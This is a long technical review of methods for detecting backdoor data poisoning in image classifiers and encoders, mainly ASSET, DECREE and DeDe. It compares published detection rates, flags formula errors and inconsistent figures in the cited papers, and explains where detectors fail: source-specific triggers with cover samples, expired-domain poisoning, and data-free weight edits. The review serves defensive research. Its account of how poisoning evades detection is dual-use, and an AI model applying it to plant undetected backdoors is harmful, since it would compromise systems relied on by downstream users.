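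Pan and colleagues consider a defender who already has a set of purely poisoned samples. The detector could raise the loss on those alone, so the factor ε would become 1. Memorising the samples would do no harm, since a memorised poisoned sample still has a high loss. No defender has such a set, but a batch that is mostly poison would give much of the same benefit. By the formula above, increasing the share of poison from 5% to 80% would make the push about 16 times stronger. ASSET therefore adds a second, inner loop that selects likely poison from each batch.

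### The inner loop

Before running ASSET, the defender trains an ordinary model on the suspect data. This model probably acquires the backdoor, but the defender uses it only to get information about the samples. The inner loop passes the model's outputs to a small network, M, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each image. M has two layers and 128 hidden units, so it is too small to memorise much. If it receives ten logits, it has about 1,500 weights, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18 that Pan and colleagues use for CIFAR-10.

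M learns to output 0 for images from the base set and 1 for images from the suspect set. Its loss is binary cross-entropy. For an output m and a target y of 0 or 1, this is

loss(m, y) = −y log m − (1 − y) log(1 − m)

The published formula has the wrong sign on its second term, and the text describes a step that increases the loss where the pseudocode decreases it. The pseudocode is consistent with the goal. It takes one step to lower the loss on the base batch with target 0, then one to lower the loss on the suspect batch with target 1, and repeats.

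Clean images occur in both batches and so receive both targets, which puts M's output for them in between. Poisoned images receive only the target 1. If M could fit the data perfectly, its output for any kind of image would be that kind's share of the suspect data, divided by the sum of its shares of the suspect data and the base set. At a poison ratio of 5%, that is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49, for clean images and 1 for poisoned ones. Poisoned images would score 1 in this ideal case however rare they were. The real M falls short of this because it trains on small batches and its only input is the backdoored model's outputs.

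Those outputs are the same kind of evidence that several earlier detectors used without success. But the inner loop has an easier task. It only has to return a group of images that are mostly poisoned, so Pan and colleagues favour precision over finding every poisoned image.

ASSET converts M's outputs to a statistic called adjusted outlyingness and selects the images that score at least 2. Selecting a fixed number of images would usually be wrong, because one batch may contain ten poisoned images and the next none. A fixed cutoff on M's raw outputs would also usually be wrong, because the outputs shift from batch to batch.

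A simpler statistic divides a value's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of values from the median. But *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video* (2016) points out that a single measure of spread can't describe lopsided data. Most incomes, for example, lie close together, with a long tail of higher ones, so this statistic makes many unremarkable high incomes look like outliers.

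Adjusted outlyingness uses a separate scale on each side of the median. *Finding Outliers in Surface Data and Video* (2016) defines the scale with a boxplot whose whiskers, the lines marking the range of ordinary values, allow for skew. For a value x above the median,

AO(x) = (x − median) / (end of upper whisker − median)

and the same applies below the median with the lower whisker. Suppose M's outputs for a batch have a median of 0.50 and an upper whisker that ends at 0.60. An image with an output of 0.75 has an AO of 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5, so ASSET keeps it as likely poison. An image at 0.65 has an AO of 1.5 and doesn't qualify. If the whisker in another batch ends at 0.70, the AO of an image at 0.75 is only 1.25. The statistic is also high for values far below the median, which an implementation has to ignore because only outputs close to 1 suggest poison.

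### The outer loop and the final threshold

With the inner loop in place, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw one batch from the base set and one from the suspect set.
2. Take a step that lowers the detector's logit variance on the base batch.
3. Run the inner loop on both batches to pick out the most suspicious images in the suspect batch.
4. Take a step that raises L_max on those images only.

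After the last round, the defender computes L_max for every sample in the suspect set and needs a threshold to separate high losses from low ones. The threshold should catch as many poisoned samples as possible, even if it flags a few clean ones, which is the opposite of the inner loop's priority.

Pan and colleagues explain that fitting two bell curves to the losses and treating the higher one as poison goes wrong when poison is rare. Clean losses often have more than one peak, so both curves fit the clean samples, and the few poisoned ones have little influence on either.

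ASSET sets aside the half of the samples with the highest losses, which should include all the poison if the attacker poisoned no more than half of the dataset. It fits a single bell curve to the remaining losses. It then flags every sample in the full dataset whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below 10⁻⁶. For a curve with a standard deviation of 1, this cutoff is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean.

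The real margin is smaller, because setting aside the upper half makes the fitted curve too narrow. If few samples were poisoned and the clean samples' losses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cut would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean and flag about 1% of the clean samples, which is close to the false positive rates in most of the paper's tests. If half of the clean samples' losses were instead bunched near zero and the rest were spread along a long tail, the rule would flag many more clean samples.

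### Results on labelled data

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven earlier methods across 56 attack settings. Most tests used CIFAR-10, and others used STL-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the main comparisons, the base set was 1,000 images from the dataset's test set, with the labels removed.

The table shows the results, in percentages, for a ResNet-18 classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the attack success rate without a defence and after retraining on the data that remained after ASSET's filtering. Confusion training was the strongest earlier method on average. It trains a model on the suspect data and randomly labelled clean images. The random labels stop the model from learning ordinary image content, so samples it can still fit are likely to be poisoned. ISSBA uses an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, while the label-consistent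 attack and Sleeper Agent are clean-label attacks.

| Attack and poison ratio | ASSET TPR | ASSET FPR | Confusion training TPR | ASR, no defence | ASR after ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 99.5 | 0.55 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 2.68 |
| Blended, 5% | 100 | 0.00 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 0.44 |
| WaNet, 10% | 90.7 | 8.09 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 1.89 |
| ISSBA, 1% | 95.6 | 0.36 | 96.6 | 92.6 | 1.55 |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 96.2 | 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 1.16 |
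| Sleeper Agent, 1% | 96.6 | 0.39 | 95.2 | 76.7 | 1.14 |
| Narcissus, 0.05% | 92.0 | 0.34 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 9.68 |
| Average | 95.8 | 1.49 | 83.5 | 94.3 | 2.65 |

ASSET's large lead in average TPR comes entirely from the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, confusion training has an average TPR of 97.5% and ASSET 96.4%, but ASSET has a lower average FPR, at 1.7% against 5.0%.

Narcissus is hard to detect because the attacker optimises its faint pattern to resemble the features of the target class, and the attack needs only 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. Six of the seven earlier methods found none of the 25, and Beatrix found 3. ASSET found 23, but also flagged about 170 clean images. After retraining, the attack success rate was 9.68%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

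ASSET missed about 465 of the 5,000 WaNet images, but the attack still failed after retraining. In contrast, about 30 missed images can be enough for a BadNets or blended attack to work. WaNet probably needs many more, since Gao and colleagues could not get a high success rate with it at a poison ratio of 1%. A detector's TPR is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how many poisoned samples the attack needs.

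Filtering did not reduce the model's accuracy on clean images, which averaged 94.1% without a defence and 94.6% after ASSET. The defender also doesn't need to know the poison ratio in advance. Pan and colleagues varied it from 0.05% to 50% for BadNets and the blended attack, and ASSET never left more than 17 poisoned images in the dataset. Confusion training, whose settings suit small ratios, left all 25,000 poisoned images when half the dataset was poisoned.

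An attacker might also plant several backdoors at once. In one test, BadNets, WaNet, ISSBA and the blended attack each targeted a different class of the same dataset. ASSET's TPR ranged from 86.8% for WaNet to 100% for the blended attack, with an overall FPR of 0.36%. Confusion training's average TPR was nearly as high, at 93.7% compared with ASSET's 95.2%.

### Unlabelled data and fine-tuning

Unlabelled training is closer to how developers build general-purpose encoders. Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. ASSET detected 91.5% of the images with a checkerboard trigger, 96.0% of those with a coloured square and 97.4% of the CTRL images. Its average TPR was 95.0%, with an FPR of 0.54%. The best earlier method, Beatrix, had an average TPR of 25.7%. They could not test confusion training because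 it needs labels.

For CTRL, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 81.4% to 2.47%. The other two attacks were weak even without a defence, with the model putting 404 triggered test images in the attacker's category for the checkerboard and 435 for the square. After filtering, the counts fell to 100 and 87, close to the 79 in a test with no attack.

ASSET found the poisoned samples even from those weak attacks, probably because the detector is a separate network. Its training rewards it for responding to the trigger, even if the encoder's training hardly did. The inner loop still uses the encoder's outputs, but only for a rough first selection.

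An encoder trained without labels has no predefined number of classes, so the defender has to choose how many logits to use. ASSET's TPR on CTRL stayed between 92.6% and 97.4% with 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 logits. The FPR was 2.81% with 1,000 logits and below 0.4% with the other three settings.

The results held for three other encoder training methods, including masked autoencoding, in which the network learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The lowest TPR was 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on the ImageNet subset, where the encoders were vision transformers. Pan and colleagues left out attacks on CLIP because training CLIP also requires text, but they ran one small experiment on a text classifier.

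In the transfer-learning tests, where the developer fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on poisoned data, ASSET detected between 95.2% and 99.2% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 samples. It averaged 97.2%, with a mean false positive rate of 0.50%. The best earlier method, SPECTRE, detected 70.4% on average. The remaining attack success rates were somewhat higher than after training from scratch, at 10.2% for BadNets and 16.2% for the blended attack.

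ASSET's advantage was much smaller on STL-10, where it averaged 96.8% and confusion training averaged 94.0%. Confusion training had averaged only 63.8% on CIFAR-10 because it flagged nothing in the blended test, but it caught 98.7% of the poison in the corresponding STL-10 test. The methods seem to differ here mainly because confusion training sometimes fails completely.

### What the inner loop adds, and what it all costs

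To measure the effect of the inner loop, Pan and colleagues ran the detector with and without it on two BadNets datasets.

| | TPR, 5% poison | FPR, 5% poison | TPR, 20% poison | FPR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop only | 39.0 | 37.3 | 96.6 | 0.83 |
| Both loops | 99.5 | 5.24 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

At a poison ratio of 5%, the outer loop alone is barely better than chance, since it flags nearly the same share of clean images as of poisoned ones. At 20%, it works well without the inner loop. This fits the formula ε(C − P), under which the push is four times as strong at 20%. Offsetting losses alone therefore fails at the poison ratios a careful attacker would use, and the good results on rare poison depend on the inner loop. The FPR of 5.24% is much higher than the 0.55% in the main results for the same attack, ratio and TPR, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

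ASSET takes about as long as training the model a second time. On one GTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, training the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier took 1,800 seconds and ASSET took another 1,800, for a total of 3,600. The methods that only analyse embeddings need the same trained model but add much less time: 63 seconds for the spectral score, 123 for activation clustering, 137 for SPECTRE and 782 for Beatrix. Confusion training took 6,300 seconds in total.

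An hour is not long, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 tiny images. If ASSET also doubled training time on larger datasets, it would add around 100 GPU-hours for a CLIP model trained on the 2.3 million pairs from CC3M. A full pretraining dataset can be more than a hundred times larger.

### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have found ASSET less reliable, mostly because of false alarms. *RPP* (2026) presents a competing detector for imbalanced datasets and includes results for ten attacks. The table compares six of them with the original figures, in percent, though the experimental settings may differ.

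| Attack | TPR, Pan et al. | FPR, Pan et al. | TPR, *RPP* | FPR, *RPP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5 | 0.55 | 89.9 | 17.8 |
| Blended | 100 | 0.00 | 83.1 | 16.0 |
| WaNet | 90.7 | 8.09 | 93.0 | 11.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.6 | 0.36 | 91.2 | 8.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6 | 0.39 | 52.9 | 15.4 |
| Narcissus | 92.0 | 0.34 | 92.1 | 4.3 |

On BadNets, the much simpler activation clustering did better than ASSET in the *RPP* tests, with a TPR of 97.8% and an FPR of 2.8%. But ASSET's result on Narcissus, which is its most distinctive, held up and is its best replicated. Gao and colleagues also confirmed it, with a TPR of 90.72% and an FPR of 1.46%.

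The choice of network may explain part of the gap. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also failed to match the published figures for BadNets and the blended attack when it used PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Detection improved with ResNet-18, which Pan and colleagues recommend, but complex triggers that vary between images and take longer to learn remained hard to detect. In tests on backdoored encoders, Hou and colleagues likewise report a high AUC for ASSET against BadEncoder but weaker results against CTRL.

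Gao and colleagues found that ASSET has a more serious problem with source-specific backdoors, which work only on images of one class. In their test, the trigger made the model label aeroplanes as automobiles but had no effect on other images. The attacker gets this behaviour by adding cover samples, which are images of other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. ASSET caught 73.38% of the poisoned images and flagged 37.52% of the clean ones, while confusion training caught 96.80% of the poisoned images and flagged 2.35% of the clean ones.

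The cover samples, which contain the trigger but count as clean, can explain at most about 4 percentage points of the 37.52% false alarm rate, because they made up only 4% of the dataset. Gao and colleagues also ran ASSET on a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison in it, and it flagged 37.02% of the images. Confusion training flagged 6.59%, and their own method, Telltale, flagged 1.24%.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to ASSET's assumption that the dataset is poisoned. The algorithm does not first check whether any samples are poisoned, so when a batch is entirely clean, the inner loop may still pick out a few unusual images. The outer loop then raises the loss of those images and similar ones. Over many rounds, this could split clean images into two groups. The same risk should exist when poison is very rare, since most batches are then clean, but the low FPRs on Narcissus suggest that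 a few poisoned images can be enough to guide the detector.

Most datasets contain no deliberate poison, so this matters for routine filtering. One remedy, used in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is to look for evidence of poisoning before flagging individual samples. *SCR* approximates each sample's embedding with a weighted average of clean embeddings from the same class, then subtracts the approximation. It treats a class as suspicious if what remains is shifted in the same direction for many samples, and the shift is much stronger than in other classes. It keeps every sample in the other classes, so it removes nothing from a dataset in which no class stands out.

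With 30 clean labelled images per class, *SCR* averaged a TPR above 99.5% and an FPR below 2% on each of three datasets, across up to twelve attacks. It is less general than ASSET because it needs labels and its class screening assumes that the attacker has a single target class. Yang and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors but not with ASSET, and they did not test it against Narcissus.

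## What does ASSET need that the user of a released model lacks?

In every setting that Pan and colleagues tested, the defender has the whole suspect dataset and knows how the model learns from it. Someone who downloads a trained encoder has the model but not the data.

| What ASSET needs | What the user of a downloaded encoder has |
|---|---|
| The suspect training set | Usually nothing, or a list of links to images |
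| A clean base set from the same distribution | Public images that may not resemble the training data |
| A model trained on the suspect data | The encoder itself, if the attacker poisoned its training data |
| An untrained network to become the detector | Any standard architecture |
| The means to retrain the model | Perhaps the training method, rarely the computing power |

The user already has the encoder, which saves some work because ASSET's inner loop requires a model that has already learned the trigger. But the user has no suspect samples to run through the encoder.

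ASSET only returns a list of suspicious samples, so the backdoor stays until someone trains a new model without them. Training on the 400 million pairs behind OpenAI's CLIP would take about 17,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor at the speed Huang, Erfani and colleagues reached with part of CC3M. Pan and colleagues also tried making a model unlearn the trigger, which takes less computation but still requires the flagged samples.

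A user who fine-tunes a downloaded encoder on their own labelled pictures has everything ASSET needs to check those pictures for poison. This check does not address a backdoor already in the encoder, since Pan and colleagues used clean pretrained models in their fine-tuning tests.

### How good the base set has to be

The base set can be very small. With only ten clean images, one for each class of CIFAR-10, ASSET found 98.2% of BadNets samples with a false positive rate of 1.04%. With 5,000 images, it found 99.5% with a false positive rate of 0.22%. For the blended attack, it found at least 99.9% of poisoned samples at every base set size tested. Both attacks had a poison ratio of 5%, so these results don't show that ten images would be enough for rarer poison or a more varied dataset.

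The source of the images matters much more. Pan and colleagues searched for BadNets samples in CIFAR-10 using base sets from four different datasets, with these results in percent:

| Source of the base set | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6 | 0.81 |
| STL-10 | 87.3 | 3.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.0 | 100.0 |

CIFAR-100 worked better than STL-10, even though STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shows different kinds of objects. CIFAR-100's pictures come from the same collection of tiny web images as CIFAR-10's, while STL-10's come from ImageNet, so the result suggests that the general look of the images matters more than their subjects.

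The STL-10 result may not be good enough to stop the attack, though Pan and colleagues consider it acceptable. A TPR of 87.3% leaves about 320 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset. In their main BadNets test, Beatrix left only 155 poisoned images, and the retrained model still gave the attacker's label to 55.6% of triggered inputs.

With traffic signs as the base set, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones. The clean images were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with no counterpart in the base set, so nothing cancelled the increase in their loss. The exact figures are harder to explain. ASSET sets its threshold using the half of the images with the lowest loss, and at a poison ratio of 5%, at least 90% of that half is clean. Some clean images should therefore fall well inside the fitted curve, unless the losses were spread over an enormous range.

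The base set must also be free of poison. When Pan and colleagues put poisoned images into a base set of 1,000, the true positive rate fell from 99.5% to 85.4% with one poisoned image, 78.7% with five and 0.16% with ten.

Even one poisoned image could make the filtering useless. In the main BadNets test, Anti-Backdoor Learning had a true positive rate of 85.4% but left 365 poisoned images in the dataset, and the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time after retraining.

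The collapse at ten images is larger than the basic formula for ASSET's objective predicts. If the base set has a poison ratio of β, the push that separates poisoned from clean samples is proportional to ε − β instead of ε. Ten poisoned images in a base set of 1,000 would reduce that factor from 5% to 4%. The rest of the collapse probably comes from how the detector learns over many rounds, which Pan and colleagues do not analyse.

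A developer therefore can't draw a base set at random from the suspect data. At a poison ratio of 0.1%, the probability that 1,000 random images are all clean is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At a ratio of 5%, it is practically zero. A person could check ten images by eye, but would miss a trigger that isn't visible, such as CTRL's changes to colour frequencies.

Users of a downloaded encoder also can't tell whether their pictures are more like CIFAR-100 or the traffic signs in this test unless they know what the training data looked like, no matter how many clean scenes they photograph.

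### Why the pretraining data is missing

Some developers never publish their training data. For example, OpenAI released CLIP's encoders but not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained them on (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*).

Datasets published as lists of links also shrink as the links expire. Huang, Erfani and colleagues wanted to use all of CC3M, which originally had more than three million pairs, but could retrieve only 2.3 million.

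Attackers can buy the expired domains, so two people who download the same list in different years may get different images. A user who rebuilds the dataset today could find it clean even though the developer trained on a poisoned version.

Even for a user with a complete copy of the data, its size is a further obstacle, because running ASSET takes about as long as training a model.

None of this data would help if the attacker altered the finished model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that adds a backdoor to a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds by modifying its parameters, without using any data. ASSET would then search a clean dataset, and its false alarms could lead a developer to discard much of the data and wrongly conclude that they had found the backdoor's source.

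### Running ASSET on other images

The BackdoorIDS paper (Huang et al.) argues that ASSET's reliance on training data makes it unsuitable for third-party encoders. But ASSET's algorithm only compares two sets of images, regardless of where the suspect images come from, so in principle the suspect set could be images sent to a finished model.

Hou and colleagues did something close to this when they compared ASSET with their own detector, DeDe. They took encoders that already had backdoors, trained ASSET on mixtures of clean and triggered images, and tested it on 10,000 images. Half of the images were triggered in one experiment and 1% in the other. The base set had 5,000 clean images for the encoders trained by ordinary contrastive learning and 500 for the CLIP encoders. TPR and FPR are in percent.

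| Attack | TPR, half triggered | FPR, half triggered | AUC, half triggered | TPR, 1% triggered | FPR, 1% triggered | AUC, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 84.9 | 4.0 | 0.978 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.901 |
| CTRL | 89.6 | 30.2 | 0.799 | 91.0 | 31.1 | 0.799 |
| DRUPE | 94.7 | 27.6 | 0.858 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 0.858 |
| Patch on CLIP | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.555 | 54.4 | 47.8 | 0.555 |
| BadCLIP | 99.8 | 49.4 | 0.773 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.943 |

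For CTRL at 1%, the paper gives a TPR of 31.1% and an FPR of 91.0%. No detector with those rates could have an AUC above about 0.37, so the table here is based on the assumption that the two numbers were swapped.

ASSET separated the two groups well for BadEncoder and moderately well for most other attacks. This shows that it can work without the encoder's original training data, because Hou and colleagues' CLIP encoders started from models trained on CC3M, while the test images came from ImageNet, the dataset used to add the backdoor.

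However, the results are too uneven to rely on. ASSET was barely better than chance on the plain patch attack on CLIP, although patches are among the easiest triggers to find in a classifier's training data. The small base set may be part of the reason, since its 500 images leave out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Against BadCLIP, ASSET caught nearly every triggered image in the balanced test but also flagged almost half of the clean ones.

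Other details also make the figures uncertain. Hou and colleagues found ASSET's training unstable and reported the results from its best epoch (one pass through the data). This favours ASSET, because a user who doesn't know which images are triggered can't tell which epoch is best. Three of the five AUC values are also identical in the two experiments, which would be surprising if the researchers trained ASSET separately for each.

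The paper's attack success rates are also hard to reconcile with these detection rates. Hou and colleagues count a flagged test image as a failed attack, so a TPR of 99.8% against BadCLIP should leave a success rate of at most 0.2%, but they report 97.4%. The two results probably come from different set-ups.

### What a log of inputs would have to contain

The user of a downloaded encoder could save the images that their system receives and run ASSET on them. For the base set, they would need clean images from the same source, such as photographs their own staff took with the same cameras. They would also have to keep this set up to date, because if it contained only summer scenes, ordinary pictures taken in the snow might look as unusual as triggered ones.

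The log would have to contain enough triggered images for the detector to learn what they have in common. Pan and colleagues tested with as few as 25 among 50,000, but those images had labels, unlike the pictures in a log of incoming inputs. Hou and colleagues used at least 100 triggered test images. An attacker who wants to get past a face-recognition gate only once would leave a single triggered image in the log, which ASSET would probably miss.

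The computation is manageable for small images, especially as the user already has the backdoored model. But the result arrives only after the system has acted on the inputs, so this would be an audit and could not block triggered inputs.

An audit could still be useful. If many of the flagged pictures had the same odd mark in the corner, the user would have good evidence of a backdoor and a sample of its trigger, and could stop using the encoder or block pictures with that mark. But if nobody had attacked the system, the log would contain no triggered images, and ASSET might still flag a large share of it, as it did with Gao and colleagues' clean dataset.

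### BYE and DECREE

Huang and colleagues make the same objection about training data to two other methods, BYE and DECREE, but these methods have quite different needs.

BYE uses attention maps, which show how strongly an encoder responds to each part of an image. A patch trigger tends to concentrate the encoder's attention on one small area, while attention on a clean image is more spread out. According to Huang and colleagues, BYE computes these maps for a whole dataset and sorts the images into two clusters, one clean and one poisoned. Like activation clustering, it therefore needs many images and can't classify a single image on its own. Huang and colleagues also expect it to perform poorly on blended triggers, which don't draw attention to a single spot.

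DECREE inspects the encoder instead of searching a dataset. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving very different pictures nearly the same embedding once they carry the trigger. In one backdoored encoder that Feng and colleagues examined, random CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

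Since the defender does not know the trigger, DECREE searches for a pattern that has this effect. It optimises a pattern t and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel in an image x the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

The published formula swaps m and 1 − m, which does not fit the goal of finding a small mask. DECREE looks for the smallest mask that gives the altered images an average similarity above 0.99. It then divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. For encoders whose trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, the average mask size was about 114 out of a possible 3,072, or 0.037. A clean encoder has no trigger, so DECREE has to cover much more of the image to make the embeddings similar.

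Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It identified 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took less than 20 seconds on average.

DECREE normally uses 1,000 images from the pretraining data for this search, although 50 gave almost the same result in one test. The images don't have to come from that data. When Feng and colleagues used STL-10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10, DECREE still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. It also identified 69 of 72 backdoored CLIP encoders, with no false alarms on 24 clean ones, even though CLIP's training data is not public. The claim that DECREE depends on training data is therefore wrong, at least for the attacks in these tests.

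DECREE's more serious limitation is the range of backdoors it can find. Feng and colleagues designed it for patch-like triggers that work almost every time. It missed CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image. It also missed an encoder backdoored with the attack from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, which succeeded less than 10% of the time. In Hou and colleagues' tests, it failed to identify the DRUPE backdoor. A clean result from DECREE is therefore good evidence against a simple patch backdoor but weak evidence against other kinds.

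### Scanning the classifier

A user might instead scan the classifier they built on the encoder. Feng and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse, an older tool that searches for a small trigger for each class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small. Their encoder had a backdoor that made it represent triggered images like a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a classifier for digits, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor in classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which had no class for the digit and scored only 1.23 and 1.49. Whether the scan detects a backdoored encoder can therefore depend on which classifier the user builds on it.

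Newer scanners need even less data. HTell, by Yu and colleagues, needs no images from the user. It feeds random numbers into a classifier's final layers, which normally receive embeddings, and checks whether one class gets unusually strong responses. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of the representation space that belongs to the attacker's class, so more random points land in or near it. HTell identified 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It can't scan a bare encoder, which has no classification layer.

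*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) addresses a backdoor that a scan of the encoder would miss. In the setting it covers, a company adapts CLIP for a customer by training a small extra network, which adjusts the text that CLIP compares with each picture. The backdoor is in this network, and the encoders are unchanged. CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated pictures. It tries to construct a faint trigger for each class, and reports a backdoor if one class is much easier to trigger than the others. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

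Both tools can also identify the class the attacker probably chose, but neither can identify which incoming pictures carry the trigger. If a scanner flags "aeroplane", blocking every picture with that label would also block all the real aeroplanes.

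## Can another dataset stand in for the missing training data?

Hou and colleagues designed DeDe to detect incoming images that carry a trigger, without access to the pretraining data. The user trains DeDe on an auxiliary dataset, which can come from another source and may even be slightly poisoned.

DeDe trains a decoder on many pictures and their embeddings to reconstruct a picture from its embedding. From the embedding of an ordinary cat photograph, the decoder can produce something like a cat. If the photograph contains the trigger, its embedding lies among those of aeroplanes, and the decoder may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or a meaningless smear. Either one looks very different from the original photograph.

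### Redrawing a picture from its embedding

The program that does the drawing is a decoder. An embedding doesn't hold enough detail to redraw a picture exactly, so DeDe also gives the decoder a few small patches of the original. The patches supply local colour and texture, and a random handful of them will usually miss most of the trigger. Training goes as follows:

1. Run an auxiliary image x through the suspect encoder f, whose weights stay fixed, to get the embedding f(x).
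2. Hide a random 90% of the image with a mask M, and let a small network hₑ process the patches that remain visible.
3. Let the decoder h_d combine the embedding and the visible patches into a reconstruction x̂.
4. Adjust hₑ and h_d to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.

The loss is therefore

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² over the auxiliary dataset, where x̂ = h_d(f(x), hₑ(M ⊙ x))

and ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its value in the mask.

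DeDe hides 99% of a new input when checking it, up from 90% in training. If the patches are 4 pixels wide, a 32-by-32-pixel picture has 64 of them. About six are visible in training and less than one during the check, so the decoder then has to rely almost entirely on the embedding. DeDe flags the input if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. Clean pictures should also have higher errors when less of them is visible, which uses up part of the margin between the training average and the threshold.

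Training the decoder on 50,000 small images took Hou and colleagues 71 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics processor. When Huang and colleagues reran DeDe to compare it with BackdoorIDS, checking an image took about 0.02 seconds for a small image and 0.1 seconds for one sent to CLIP.

For the CTRL attack, Hou and colleagues changed their method. They hid only 75% of each image in training and added embeddings of random noise, because CTRL moves triggered images to an otherwise empty part of the representation space. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know to make these changes.

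### Results with two auxiliary datasets

In one set of tests, the auxiliary data came from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. This was CIFAR-10 for the encoders trained by ordinary contrastive learning and ImageNet for the CLIP encoders. In the other set, the auxiliary data came from STL-10 for all encoders. Each test had 10,000 images, half of them triggered. TPR and FPR are in percent.

| Attack | TPR, related data | FPR, related data | AUC, related data | TPR, STL-10 | FPR, STL-10 | AUC, STL-10 |
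|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1 | 6.9 | 0.981 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 87.2 | 12.8 | 0.912 | 88.1 | 13.3 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 97.6 | 2.4 | 0.997 | 92.1 | 7.9 | 0.976 |
| Patch on CLIP | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 | 14.9 | 0.925 | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0.798 |

Even with STL-10, DeDe has a higher AUC than ASSET in every row, though only slightly on BadCLIP (0.798 against 0.773). After the researchers discarded the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% for every attack except BadCLIP, where it was 30.5%.

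STL-10 isn't very far out of distribution here, despite Hou and colleagues' label, because its classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's and its images come from ImageNet. The CLIP results do show that DeDe can work without any of the encoders' pretraining data, which was CC3M.

### A threshold that no user could set

In nearly every row of the table, TPR and FPR add up to 100%. When half of the inputs are triggered, the share that a detector flags is (TPR + FPR) / 2, so DeDe flagged almost exactly half of the inputs in each of those tests. A threshold of 1.5 times the training error would be very unlikely to produce that result in ten tests. The paper describes the threshold only as the "default result" of scikit-learn, a software library, but scikit-learn's standard function for ROC curves returns the rates at every possible threshold and doesn't choose one.

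A user can't reproduce this cut-off without knowing what share of their inputs is triggered. If none are triggered, flagging half of them gives a false positive rate of 50%.

The paper's appendix repeats the tests with only 1% of the images triggered. With STL-10 as the auxiliary data, the FPR rose from 2.8% to 8.2% for BadEncoder and fell from 27.9% to 19.3% for BadCLIP. A fixed error threshold should have kept the FPR about the same, since the clean images are of the same kind. The share of all inputs flagged in these tests works out at 1% for the patch on CLIP, 4% or 9% for DRUPE, 9% for BadEncoder, and 20% for both CTRL and BadCLIP. The researchers seem to have chosen a separate number of images to flag for each attack, so a user can't judge from the published rates how well DeDe's own threshold rule works.

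The AUC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It shouldn't depend on the share of triggered images either, yet DeDe's AUC on BadCLIP with STL-10 was 0.798 in the balanced tests and 0.936 in the tests where 1% of the images were triggered. With 100 triggered images, chance could plausibly explain a difference of about 0.05, but not 0.138. In the 1% tests, DeDe's AUC on BadCLIP was also higher with STL-10 than with ImageNet (0.903). The low AUC of 0.798 is therefore weak evidence that STL-10 is a poor substitute.

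### Other groups' tests of DeDe

Huang and colleagues also trained DeDe on STL-10 and got much worse results. The table compares their rates, in percent, with the original ones from the balanced tests.

| Attack | TPR, Hou et al. | FPR, Hou et al. | TPR, Huang et al. | FPR, Huang et al. | Encoder and test images in Huang et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 97.2 | 2.8 | 89.0 | 18.5 | ResNet-18, house numbers |
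| DRUPE | 92.1 | 7.9 | 69.9 | 20.9 | ResNet-34, traffic signs |
| BadCLIP | not tested | not tested | 70.2 | 25.3 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
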